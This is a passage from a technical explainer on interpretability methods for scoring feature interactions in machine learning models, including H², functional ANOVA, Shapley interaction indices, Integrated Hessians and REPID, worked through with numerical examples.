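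So H² is useful for measuring what share of a pair's joint effect is non-additive, but the energy is better for ranking pairs by strength.

### Interactions that cancel in the average

Both scores average the predictions before measuring the interaction, so they can miss interactions that depend on a third variable. Suppose the output is x₁·x₂ when x₃ = 1 and −x₁·x₂ when x₃ = 0, where x₃ is a fair coin flip independent of the other variables. The two formulas average to zero for every combination of x₁ and x₂, so the averaged surface is flat and the energy is zero, although x₁ and x₂ interact in every row. H² is then 0/0, or zero if the model also has a main effect of either variable.

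The energies of the other pairs depend on which values x₁ and x₂ can take. If the two variables are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each forms a non-additive surface with x₃, with an energy of 0.0625. A ranking would then put the two pairs that contain the switch variable first and the pair of x₁ and x₂ last. If the values are instead −1 and 1, all three surfaces are flat and every pair has zero energy.

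Exact cancellation requires a perfect balance, but partial cancellation is common. If the positive formula applies to 75% of the rows, the average interaction is half as large as the interaction in each row and has a quarter of the energy. An interaction can also lose energy without changing sign. In the running example, the formula 4·x₁·x₂ has an interaction energy of 1 where it applies, but it applies to only half of the rows, so the averaged surface has an energy of 0.25. More generally, if the switch variable is independent of the pair, an interaction present in a share q of the rows keeps only q² of its energy, so an interaction present in a tenth of the rows keeps 1%.

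In Friedman's example with continuous variables, part of the generating function is 15·(x₄ + 0.4)·(x₅ − 0.6)·(x₆ + 0.2), where all three variables average zero. The coefficient of x₄·x₅ is therefore 15·(x₆ + 0.2), which is 33 when x₆ = 2 and −27 when x₆ = −2, but only 3 on average. Friedman fitted a model to noisy data from this function and also found a weak interaction between x₄ and x₅ overall, but strong, opposite interactions at the two extremes of x₆. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that x₄ and x₅ act almost separately.

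Gao and Sun acknowledge this limitation. Their guarantee does not cover such cases, because in it a pair counts as interacting only if its averaged surface is non-additive.

One remedy is to compute the interaction energy of each row's own table of predictions and then average the energies, instead of averaging the tables first. This needs no new predictions, because the model already produces a table for each row. In the running example, the score becomes (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the extra 0.25 is the energy of the three-variable interaction. In the sign-flip example with values of 0 and 1, the score becomes 0.0625 instead of zero. However, fitting errors in the individual tables no longer cancel, so pairs with no real interaction would also score higher. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* defines an interaction through the average of a squared quantity, and this score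 is closer to that definition than H² is.

The same paper defines a companion statistic that measures whether a variable interacts with any others. It compares the model's output with the sum of two functions, one of that variable alone and one of all the others. In the sign-flip example with values of −1 and 1, every pair score is zero, but this statistic is 1, its maximum here, for each of the three variables. High values of this statistic combined with low pair scores therefore point to an interaction among three or more variables. Finding where such an interaction changes is a separate task that requires splitting the data.

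### Functional ANOVA and the division between main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA, the split of a function into main effects and interactions, does not stop at pairs. When the variables are independent, the energies of all its components add up to the variance of the function. For the running example, the parts are:

| Component | Energy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0.5625 | 33.3% |
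| x₂ alone | 0.25 | 14.8% |
| x₃ alone | 0.0625 | 3.7% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.25 | 14.8% |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.0625 | 3.7% |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.25 | 14.8% |
| all three | 0.25 | 14.8% |

This is a fuller account than any list of pair scores, since it shows how much of the model the pairs leave out. But the split requires a rule about what counts as a main effect. Take the product x₁·x₂ of two fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. We could call the whole product an interaction and set both main effects to zero. The interaction table then contains 0, 0, 0 and 1, and its root mean square is 0.5. We could also write the product as

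x₁·x₂ = −¼ + ½·x₁ + ½·x₂ + (x₁ − ½)·(x₂ − ½).

Now each variable has a main effect, and the interaction table contains only ¼ and −¼, with a root mean square of 0.25. Both versions give the same predictions. We could also add 100·x₁ to the main effect of x₁ and subtract it from the interaction table, which would make the score very large without changing the predictions.

The usual rule requires every row and column of the interaction table to average zero. Only the second version satisfies it. That version also leaves the least energy in the interaction, because it moves everything that either variable alone can explain into the main effects. Subtracting row and column means from a partial-dependence surface applies the same rule.

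The averages need weights, so the result depends on the data as well as the model. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 in only 10% of the rows, the energy of x₁·x₂ falls from 0.0625 to 0.0081, even though the product is unchanged, because the rows in which it has an effect are rarer.

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses this decomposition to explain neural networks. It divides each variable's range into a few bins and records which bins each data row falls into. It then fits one large regression to the network's predictions, with a coefficient for each bin of each variable and for each combination of bins of each pair. Next, it centres each pair's table of coefficients so that the rows and columns average zero, and moves any leftover constant into the overall mean. The centred table is the pair's *interaction map*, which shows where the two variables raise or lower the prediction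 beyond their main effects. The pair score is the root mean square of the map.

The main advantage of this method is the map, which keeps the signs and locations that a single number loses. The regression also uses predictions for real rows only, so the network never processes an impossible combination of values. The drawback is that the map is coarse with few bins, while with many bins some cells contain hardly any data. On a small dataset on airfoil noise, Kim and colleagues recovered the network's strongest pairs best with five bins per variable, and less well with three, seven or nine.

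Kim and colleagues define the correct map using conditional means, as the mean output given both variables minus the separate effects given each one. When the variables are correlated, this formula finds the same false interaction in an additive function as conditional replacement did earlier. The regression largely avoids this error because main effects alone can fit an additive function, apart from differences within bins. Its results can therefore disagree with the map Kim and colleagues judge it against.

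When variables are correlated, the components of the variation also overlap, so their shares no longer add up to 100%. In Kim and colleagues' breakdown of the airfoil model, the sums of squares for the main effects, the pairs and the unexplained remainder add up to about 77,100, although the total variation is 46,600. They report the remainder as 26.3%, which is its share of the 77,100. Its share of the actual variation is 43.5%, so main effects and pairs describe much less of this model than one would conclude from the table.

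ORACLE's pair maps also cannot show an interaction that changes sign with a balanced switch variable, because the pair component is then zero and the remainder contains the whole effect.

### Scores from residuals and from network weights

Two other methods avoid partial-dependence surfaces. In 2013 Lou, Caruana and colleagues proposed FAST to decide which pairs to add to an additive model. It uses the training data and doesn't need a separate model to explain. FAST first fits the additive model and calculates the error for each row. For each pair of variables, it then tries one cut on each variable, which divides the rows into four groups, and predicts the mean error within each group. The pair's score is the largest reduction in squared error from any combination of cuts.

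With noise-free data from the running example, the additive model leaves a mean error of either 0.5 or −0.5 in each of the four groups that x₁ and x₂ define. Predicting these mean errors reduces the mean squared error by 0.25, which equals the interaction energy.

On real data, the additive model rarely captures every main effect perfectly. If it misses some curvature in x₁, a cut on x₁ reduces the error whichever variable it is paired with, so x₁ appears to interact with every other variable. FAST can therefore also mistake a main effect for an interaction. When Gao and Sun used prediction accuracy to choose how many of FAST's pairs to keep, 83% of the false pairs contained one variable with a main effect. FAST also misses the interaction in the sign-flip rule, because the errors in each of the four groups average zero.

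Neural Interaction Detection reads the weights of a trained neural network. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from the structure of such a network. Each *hidden unit* in the first layer adds up the inputs, multiplied by weights, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before. Two variables can interact only if they reach a common unit at some point, because the final output is just a weighted sum of the last layer. To keep the calculation fast, Tsang and colleagues examine only the first layer. Their score for a pair is

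ω(j, k) = Σₛ zₛ · min(|wₛⱼ|, |wₛₖ|),

where the sum covers the units of the first layer, wₛⱼ is the weight of variable xⱼ in unit s, and zₛ measures the influence of that unit on the output. To get zₛ, they multiply the absolute weights along every path from the unit to the output and add up the products. With common nonlinear functions such as ReLU, the result is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit.

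With the minimum, a unit adds nothing to a pair's score if its weight for either variable is zero. Tsang and colleagues compared the minimum with five other ways of combining the weights, including several kinds of mean, on ten synthetic functions. The minimum recovered the most interactions before the first false one.

Because the score uses absolute weights, opposite effects in different regions do not cancel. A network that has learned the sign-flip rule must combine x₁ and x₂ somewhere, and the weights can show this. But absolute weights can also give a high score to a pair that does not interact. For example, a network with two units and output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) computes x₁ + x₂, which is additive, but the pair scores 2 because every weight is 1 or −1. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) alone, which does contain an interaction, scores only 1. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* made the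 same objection to inferring interactions from a model's individual rules, because rules that contain both variables can offset each other, and only the complete function shows whether an interaction exists.

Tsang and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. During training they penalize large weights, which pushes unnecessary connections towards zero. They also give each variable its own small network, whose output they add to that of the main network, so that the small networks can model the main effects. This helped with functions whose main effects had previously appeared as false interactions, but it can also hide real ones. One test function contains the square root of x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀², a three-variable interaction. A sum of three single-variable curves can approximate this term well, so the small networks modelled it and its pair scores fell nearly to zero.

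### The cost of adding variables

A data set with p variables has p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the number of scores. The methods differ greatly in how much computation each score takes. The table uses typical settings: a grid of 12 by 12 values and 3,000 rows for the surfaces, as in Gao and Sun; five bins for ORACLE; and 140 first-layer units for Neural Interaction Detection, as in Tsang and colleagues.

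| Method | Work for one pair | 10 variables, 45 pairs | 50 variables, 1,225 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy or H² | 432,000 predictions | 19 million predictions | 529 million predictions |
| ORACLE | 16 coefficients | 761 coefficients in one regression | 19,801 coefficients in one regression |
| FAST | one search for two cuts | 45 searches | 1,225 searches |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 140 minimums | 6,300 minimums | 171,500 minimums |

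The large number of predictions is manageable because a graphics processor can calculate many at once. Gao and Sun made about 7 million per second, including the time to train two models. At that rate, ranking 1,225 pairs takes little more than a minute. In their tests with 50 variables, FAST took 144 seconds, including the time to choose how many pairs to keep. The same ranking would be impractical with a slow model.

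ORACLE needs only one prediction per data row, however many pairs there are. Its regression is the bottleneck, because the time for an ordinary least-squares fit grows with the square of the number of coefficients. Going from 10 to 50 variables multiplies that time by almost 700. The fit also needs more rows than coefficients, which means at least 20,000 rows for 50 variables. Neural Interaction Detection takes by far the least computation once the network is trained, but it applies only to networks of this type.

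Computing time rises much faster for interactions among more than two variables, which matter because pair interactions that cancel out appear there instead. Friedman estimated that a complete search for interactions among up to four of 30 variables would take about 36 days on a laptop, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 evaluation points per surface. At the same speed, the 435 pairs alone would take about twelve minutes. The full search would take seven hours if restricted to the ten most important variables, and half an hour if restricted to the six variables that the one-variable statistic identifies as interacting.

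Friedman's own method is even faster. It approximates the model by a sum of products whose factors each depend on one variable. Averaging a product over the other variables only requires averaging their factors once and multiplying, instead of running the model again for every combination of row and grid point. Fitting the approximation took 14.5 seconds, and the search took half a second. The scores describe the approximation, so their accuracy depends on how well it fits the original model.

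## Pair scores for a single prediction

In the running example, x₁ and x₂ are among the strongest pairs by global score. Yet at (1,1,0) the output is x₁, and changing x₂ has no effect. To explain that prediction, we need a score for that row. The local methods all start from the second difference, but they take it in different contexts (values of the other variables).

### All other variables keep their actual values

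Oh's procedure for a pair, described earlier, leaves the rest of the row alone. It belongs to *localized case-based feature importance*, or CBFI, a local version of an earlier global method. In terms of mean outputs, the score is

v(all) − v(all except xᵢ) − v(all except xⱼ) + v(all except xᵢ and xⱼ).

For x₁ and x₂ at (1,1,1), this gives 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. At (1,1,0) it gives 1 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. The score is therefore positive where the model multiplies the two variables and zero where it ignores one of them. The other pairs behave differently:

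| Pair | In-context score at (1,1,1) | In-context score at (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | −1 |

Both pairs that contain the switch variable, x₃, have nonzero scores in both regions. Scoring these pairs requires replacing x₃, and half of the replacement values move the row into the other region. At (1,1,0), changing x₃ to 1 raises the output from 1 to 4. If x₂ were 0, the same change would lower the output from 1 to 0. The effect of x₃ depends on x₂, so the score of −1 for this pair is correct, but it describes what would happen if x₃ changed. The pair has the top score at (1,1,0) even though the model isn't combining x₂ and x₃ there, as the formula for that region contains neither variable.

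An in-context score can also miss an interaction. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of three variables is 1, and the row is (1,1,1). When we replace either or both of the first two variables with 0, the third keeps the output at 1, so the pair's score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The other two pairs also score zero, although the three variables are perfect substitutes.

#### A sign error

Oh's *Beyond feature attribution* gives a different pair formula for CBFI. It defines a variable's "main effect" as the prediction minus the expected prediction after replacing that variable. The pair score is the drop in output when both variables are replaced, minus the two main effects.

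For f = x₁·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips (0 or 1), the output at (1,1) is 1. Replacing either variable lowers the expected output to 0.5, and replacing both lowers it to 0.25, a drop of 0.75. Each main effect is 0.5, so the pair score is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. The second difference is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = +0.25. The printed formula is the second difference with its sign reversed, but the accompanying text describes positive values as synergy and negative values as suppression. Applying the formula with these labels would classify a plain product as suppression.

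The "main effect" is also misnamed, because it contains interaction. If the two variables take the values −1 and 1, their product has no main effects, yet the formula gives each variable a main effect of 1 at (1,1). Oh reports a main effect below 0.01 for exclusive-or. By the printed formula, it is 0.5 or −0.5 at every input and comes close to zero only when averaged over many inputs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* uses the correct sign and measures a variable's standalone effect separately, so the scores here follow that version.

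### The explained row and a baseline

*Archipelago*, the method that Tsang and colleagues propose in *How does this interaction affect me?*, replaces values with those of a single fixed baseline, such as an all-black image or a sentence of blank tokens. Sarpong and Commey treat this as the limiting case of marginal replacement, with only one background row. Archipelago calculates the second difference in two contexts, once with the other variables at their actual values and once with them at their baseline values. It then squares both results and averages them.

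With the row (1,1,1) and the baseline (0,0,0), the running example gives:

| Pair | Third variable at its actual value | Third variable at its baseline value | Archipelago score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Squaring stops the 3 and −1 of the middle pair from cancelling, but it removes the sign. The score also depends heavily on the baseline. At (1,1,0), the pair x₁ and x₂ scores 0 against the baseline (0,0,0), because x₃ is 0 in both contexts. Against (0,0,1), it scores 8, all from the baseline context.

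The score uses only two contexts because using them all would take too many predictions. With 40 variables, each at its actual or baseline value, every pair has 2³⁸ contexts, or about 275 billion. Two contexts take only 1,642 predictions for all 780 pairs, since the pairs share most of the altered rows.

This shortcut assumes that no interaction among more than three variables requires a particular mixture of actual and baseline values. Tsang and colleagues defend the assumption using the example of text, where a blank token is unlikely to form a special combination with the words around it. The assumption is harder to justify for tabular data, where a baseline value is usually an ordinary value. For example, in f = x₁·x₂·x₃·(1 − x₄), the product of x₁ and x₂ matters only if x₃ is 1 and x₄ is 0. With the row (1,1,1,1) and a baseline of zeros, neither context meets both conditions, so Archipelago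 gives the pair a score of zero.

Archipelago then merges pairs that share a variable, so the resulting groups don't overlap. In the running example at (1,1,1), all three pairs have positive scores and merge into a single group of three variables. Archipelago assigns this group the whole change from the baseline, 4, and that score doesn't show how the variables in the group differ.

### All possible contexts

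The *Shapley interaction index*, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in 1999, averages over every set of other variables that could be known:

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! · (p − |S| − 2)! / (p − 1)! ] · [ v(S with both) − v(S with xᵢ) − v(S with xⱼ) + v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out both variables. As Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain, the weights correspond to a random order. We join the pair into one artificial player, put all the players in random order, and take the second difference with the variables that come before the pair known and the rest unknown. Each possible number of known variables, from none to p − 2, therefore gets the same total weight.

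With three variables there are only two contexts, each with a weight of ½:

| Row and pair | Third variable unknown | Third variable known | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1): x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1,1,1): x₁ and x₃ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (1,1,1): x₂ and x₃ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1,1,0): x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1,1,0): x₁ and x₃ | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| (1,1,0): x₂ and x₃ | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

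The third column repeats the in-context scores. At (1,1,0), the index for x₁ and x₂ is 0.25, even though the pair is inactive there. The 0.25 comes from the context in which x₃ is unknown, as does the Shapley value of x₂ in this row.

Averaging can detect interactions that the in-context score misses. In the example where any one of three variables is enough for an output of 1, the second difference is −1 with the third variable absent and 0 with it present, so the index is −0.5, which shows that the variables substitute for each other. But averaging can also hide an interaction. Consider a majority vote among three people who all vote yes, with "no" as the replacement value. The second difference for any two of them is 1 if the third votes no, because both yes votes are then needed, and −1 if the third votes yes, because either one is then enough. These values average to zero, so the index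 is zero for every pair.

### Which axiom separates the indices

Four axioms allow only one rule for scoring single variables. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) emphasize in *Faith-Shap* that many rules satisfy the same axioms when they are extended to pairs. Each pair index therefore needs additional conditions to make it unique, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists them.

The **Shapley interaction index** satisfies additivity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but replaces efficiency with the *recursive axiom*. This axiom requires the score of a pair to equal xᵢ's Shapley value when xⱼ is always present minus xᵢ's Shapley value when xⱼ is always absent. At (1,1,1), the Shapley values already add up to the full difference of 3.25, and the pair scores add another 2.

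**k-SII** restores efficiency by adjusting the scores of smaller groups. For k = 2, the pair scores stay the same, and we subtract half of each pair score from the single scores of both its variables. The single scores at (1,1,1) fall from 1.292, 1.167 and 0.792 to 0.667, 0.417 and 0.167, and the single and pair scores again add up to 3.25. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) shows that k controls the level of detail. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary Shapley values, and setting k to the number of variables gives a full decomposition into interactions of every size.

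**Shapley–Taylor.** This index keeps efficiency and adds the *interaction distribution axiom*. When the largest groups being scored are pairs, the axiom prevents any part of a pure interaction from going to a single variable. Each variable's score is its effect when no other variable is known, which is 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at (1,1,1). Each pair gets its own interaction plus an equal share of the three-variable interaction, giving scores of 0.667, 0.417 and 0.667. At (1,1,0), the pair x₁ and x₂ scores 0.333.

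**Faith-Shap.** This index also keeps efficiency. Its extra condition is that, for any set S, the scores of all single variables and pairs inside S should add up to approximately v(S), and it uses the scores that give the best weighted least-squares fit. These scores match those of k-SII with three variables but differ with four or more.

Each of these pair scores is a weighted average of second differences, so the axioms can be compared by the weights they imply. Tsai and colleagues use the example of an 11-person team in which one person alone produces nothing. A larger group produces 1 unit per member, minus 0.1 for each pair of members, because any two people may fail to cooperate. For a given pair, the second difference is 1.9 if nobody else is present, −1.1 if one other person is, and −0.1 if two or more are.

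| Score | Weight with nobody else present | Weight with one other | Weight with all nine others | Score of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.1 |
| Shapley interaction index and k-SII | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 18.2% | 16.4% | 1.8% | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | 8.2% | 4.5% | −0.091 |

Depending on the index, the same two people complement each other, are independent, or slightly hinder each other. Tsai and colleagues expect a score close to −0.1 and count the result in favour of Faith-Shap, which puts most of its weight on medium-sized groups. That expectation is reasonable for an existing team. For someone deciding whether two people should start a project, 1.9 is the relevant score, and Shapley–Taylor's heavy weighting of small groups seems less of a defect.

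Dhamdhere and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that the Shapley interaction index makes interactions look too large. In x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁·x₂·x₃, with all variables going from 0 to 1, each pair gets c/2, for a total of 1.5c from a term worth c. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair c/3. They add that subtracting half of each variable's pair scores from its Shapley value, as k-SII does, leaves main effects of 1 − c/3, which are negative when c exceeds 3. Their formula actually gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6, which is negative only when c exceeds 6, but the objection still holds because a variable that adds 1 on its own can get a negative main effect.

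### Exact scores for decision trees

Averaging over all contexts generally requires exponentially many terms, but for decision trees an algorithm can follow all subsets through the branches at once. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced exact *SHAP interaction values* for a single prediction, calculated using the recursive axiom. At (1,1,1), the Shapley value of x₁ is 1.625 if x₂ is always known and 0.875 if x₂ is never known, so the pair score for x₁ and x₂ is the difference, 0.75. The method stores scores in a square table and splits each pair score equally between two cells, so the cells for (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₁) each contain 0.375.

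*Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the exact calculation to groups of any size and to the other indices, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) makes it faster. The most common variant, called *path-dependent*, needs no background data, but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* warns that it can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function. This happens because, when a variable is unknown, the variant follows both branches of a split and weights them by the share of training rows that took each one.

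For example, let f = x₁·x₂, where both variables are 1 in 40% of the rows, both are 0 in 40%, and they differ in the rest. If a tree splits on x₁ first, and on x₂ only when x₁ is 1, the path-dependent Shapley values at (1,1) are 0.45 for x₁ and 0.15 for x₂. If the tree splits on x₂ first, the two values swap. The pair score is 0.1 in both trees, but marginal replacement gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.4. So when variables are correlated, an "exact" tree score is exact only under that method's way of handling unknown variables.

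### Derivatives along a path

For smooth models, the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ can replace the second difference. It is the second difference over a tiny rectangle, divided by the rectangle's area. Evaluating it only at the explained row has the same weakness as the in-context score, because a network's output is often flat there. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) proposes Integrated Hessians, which adds up the second derivative along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the row x.

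The method applies Integrated Gradients, the path-based split described earlier, twice. The first application gives each variable its share of the output. That share is itself a function of the input, so the second application can divide it among the variables again. The part of xᵢ's share that goes to xⱼ is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)·(xⱼ − xⱼ′) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

with the derivative taken at the point x′ + αβ(x − x′). All the entries Γᵢⱼ, including the diagonal ones, add up to f(x) − f(x′).

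To apply this to the running example, we have to define the model for inputs between 0 and 1. We use the polynomial x₁ − x₁·x₃ + 4·x₁·x₂·x₃ and a baseline of zeros. The second derivative for x₁ and x₂ is 4·x₃, which equals 4αβ along the path from the baseline to (1,1,1). The integral is 4/9, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are both 4/9, and the pair's score is their sum, 0.889. Along the path to (1,1,0), x₃ stays at 0, so the pair's score is 0.

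Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit with exclusive-or. Against a baseline of (0,0), Integrated Gradients gives both variables a score of zero at (0,0) and at (1,1). Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two inputs. If we write the function as x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂, each variable gets a main effect of 0.5 at (1,1), and the pair gets −1, which cancels the two main effects.

Those main effects are too small, however. Each variable alone raises the output by 1, and the interaction is −2. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this problem leakage. Part of each interaction ends up on the diagonal because the second application also varies xᵢ. For x₁ + x₁·x₂², the pair gets only 4/9 of the interaction term, and the two main effects get the other 5/9. In the running example, x₂ gets a main effect of 0.444 at (1,1,1), although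 it has no effect on the output when x₁ and x₃ are 0. Janizek and colleagues inaccurately describe the diagonal as what remains after all interactions have been subtracted.

Baniecki and colleagues avoid the leak by holding xᵢ at its actual value while adding the other variables one by one, and recording how xᵢ's share changes. For x₁ + x₁·x₂², this assigns the whole interaction to the pair. One third is the influence of x₂ on x₁'s share, and two thirds is the influence of x₁ on x₂'s share. If the shares are Shapley values, the two influences always add up to the Shapley–Taylor score.

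Integrated Hessians also cannot be applied directly to networks with ReLU units. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU after training with a smooth approximation, log(1 + exp(βx))/β. A larger β follows the original network more closely but needs more points along the path. According to their bound for a one-layer network, the number of points grows in proportion to β². This fix does not work for decision trees. An advantage of the method when there are hundreds of inputs is that the same pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pairs.

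### What the sign leaves out

In *shapiq*, a software package for these indices, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues interpret positive values as synergy and negative values as redundancy. This works if both variables push the output up. If they push it down, the signs are reversed. Suppose a review scores 0 with "bad" and "awful" both blanked out, −2 with only one of them present, and −3 with both. The second word lowers the score by only 1, so the two are largely redundant, but the second difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1, which would count as synergy. Tsang and colleagues conclude that the second difference should be used only to detect interactions. Their method, Archipelago, reports the pair's contribution as the output with just these two words present minus the baseline output. Here that difference is −3.

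Oh gives a case in which even the signs of the individual effects don't help. Two independent variables are each high or low with equal probability. In the OR function, the output is 1 if at least one is high, and we explain a row in which both are. In the AND function, the output is 1 only if both are high, and we explain a row in which x₁ is high and x₂ is low. The pair scores are

- OR: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25
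- AND: 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

In both cases, a high x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 when nothing else is known and has no effect once x₂ is known. In the OR row this is because x₂ already produces the same effect as x₁, while in the AND row x₂ prevents x₁ from having any effect. A person who wants to change the outcome would therefore need to do opposite things in the two cases.

### Six labels for how a variable acts

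Oh's solution is to label each variable by comparing four *hybrid states* for every background row:

1. the explained row, unchanged;
2. the explained row with xᵢ taken from the background row;
3. the background row with xᵢ taken from the explained row;
4. the background row, unchanged.

State 1 minus state 2 is the *in-context effect* of xᵢ, and state 3 minus state 4 is its *standalone effect*. State 2 minus state 4 is the effect of all the remaining variables without xᵢ. B, A and C are the averages of these three effects over the background rows, in that order. The difference D = B − A is the interaction between xᵢ and everything else in the row, and it is zero if xᵢ acts additively.

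The rules apply in this order, with a threshold τ for the smallest effect that matters, by default a tenth of the output's standard deviation:

| Label | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both within τ of zero | No relevant effect |
| Standalone | D is within τ of zero, or within 10% of the larger of A and B | Same effect alone and in context |
| Reversed | A and B have opposite signs and both exceed τ in size | The context turns the effect around |
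| Amplified | B is larger in size than A | The context strengthens the effect |
| Redundant | C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of D | The other variables replace the lost effect |
| Gated | All remaining cases | The context weakens the effect or switches it off |

In the OR row, A = 0.25, B = 0 and C = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so x₁ is redundant. In the AND row, A and B are the same as in the OR row, but C = 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so x₁ is gated. An example of a reversed variable is x₁ in 2·x₁ − 3·x₁·x₂, where both variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising x₁ increases the output on average, but lowers it when x₂ is above 0.8.

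The four states also help narrow the search for pairs. Calculating A, B and C for every variable takes about 3np predictions, where n is the number of background rows and p is the number of variables. Oh ranks the variables by their average absolute interaction with the rest of the row and scores only the pairs among the top 12. With 200 variables, that leaves 66 pairs to score instead of 19,900.

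#### Accuracy of the labels

To test the labels, Oh fitted random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to functions such as AND, OR and the maximum of two inputs, where the correct label for x₁ follows from the function and the region the row falls in. The comparison methods turned Shapley-based scores into the same labels. The simplest used only the scores of x₁ and of its pair with x₂. Another applied the CBFI rules to Shapley-based scores, using the sign of the summed scores of all other variables in place of C. A third was given the variable that x₁ interacts with and used the sign of that variable's score.

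| Method | Overall, by type of model | Amplified | Gated | Redundant | Reversed | Standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBFI | 86–88% | 98% | 76% | 74% | 100% | 97% |
| k-SII, own scores only | 49–50% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| k-SII with all other variables | 88–91% | 98% | 73% | 89% | 100% | 95% |
| k-SII with the known partner | 91–94% | 99% | 75% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact tree scores with all other variables | 80–81% | 100% | 78% | 73% | 40% | 100% |

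The pair score lacks the information needed to tell redundant variables from gated ones, but the other Shapley-based scores contain it. The useful part of CBFI is therefore its set of rules, which work about equally well, or slightly better, on k-SII.

The rule can mislabel a variable because C lumps all the remaining variables together. If we add an independent coin flip x₃ to the AND function, so that the output is AND(x₁, x₂) + x₃, and explain the same row with x₃ = 1, the relationship between x₁ and x₂ stays the same, as do A and B. But C rises from −0.25 to +0.25, which changes the label of x₁ from gated to redundant. The running example has the same problem. At (0,1,0), x₂ is correctly labeled gated, because x₃ = 0 switches it off. At (1,1,0), x₃ switches it off in the same way, but x₁ = 1 raises C to 0.25, exactly half the size of D, and the rule returns "redundant". This could happen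 often in real data, where many variables have effects of their own. Using the partner's score instead of C avoids the problem if the analyst has identified the partner correctly.

Oh also reports that labels on fitted models agree with "the generating logic" in 95% of cases. This figure compares the labels on a fitted model with those the same rules produce on the generating function, so it measures how often fitting a model leaves the labels unchanged. A rule that is wrong in the same way on both would still score 100%. Agreement also depends on the threshold τ, because a higher threshold hides small errors in the fitted model. It is 60–70% when τ is 0.01 standard deviations of the output and 97% when τ is 0.2 standard deviations.

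Redundancy in the data differs from redundancy in the model. When Oh made x₂ a near-copy of x₁, boosted trees relied mostly on one of the two, and CBFI labelled x₂ inactive in 72% of the rows. The label correctly described the fitted model, but it did not show that x₂ carries no information.

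## Finding the regions where an interaction holds

Neither global nor local scores show where one kind of behaviour ends and another begins. Methods for finding these boundaries start from a plot of the model's predictions for one row as one variable moves through its range in steps and the others stay fixed. This plot is the row's *individual curve* for that variable, also known as an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve.

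If xⱼ interacts with no other variable, the other variables only add a constant to each curve, so the curves for different rows have the same shape and differ only in height. Curves with different shapes therefore show that xⱼ interacts with at least one other variable, but they don't identify which.

### How REPID chooses regions

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, divide the rows into regions so that the curves within each region are as close to parallel as possible:

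1. Choose a variable of interest and a grid of values for it, and compute every row's individual curve.
2. Subtract each curve's own mean, so that parallel curves become identical.
3. Measure how much the curves in a set of rows N differ from their average:

 R(N) = Σᵢ Σₖ [cᵢ(tₖ) − c̄(tₖ)]²

Here cᵢ(tₖ) is the centred curve of row i at grid value tₖ, and c̄ is the mean centred curve of the rows in N. The method then tries every possible cut on each of the other variables. Each cut divides the rows into two groups, and the method keeps the cut with the smallest total R. It then repeats the search inside each group.

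A decision tree grows the same way, except that here each row contributes a whole curve instead of one outcome. The main effect of the variable of interest is the same in every curve and cancels out of R. Centring removes all effects that don't involve that variable, so only its interactions remain. The search needs no new predictions because it only regroups existing curves.

Splitting stops when the groups become too small, the tree reaches a maximum depth, or a split's gain is less than a fraction γ of the gain from the split above it. The user sets all three limits.

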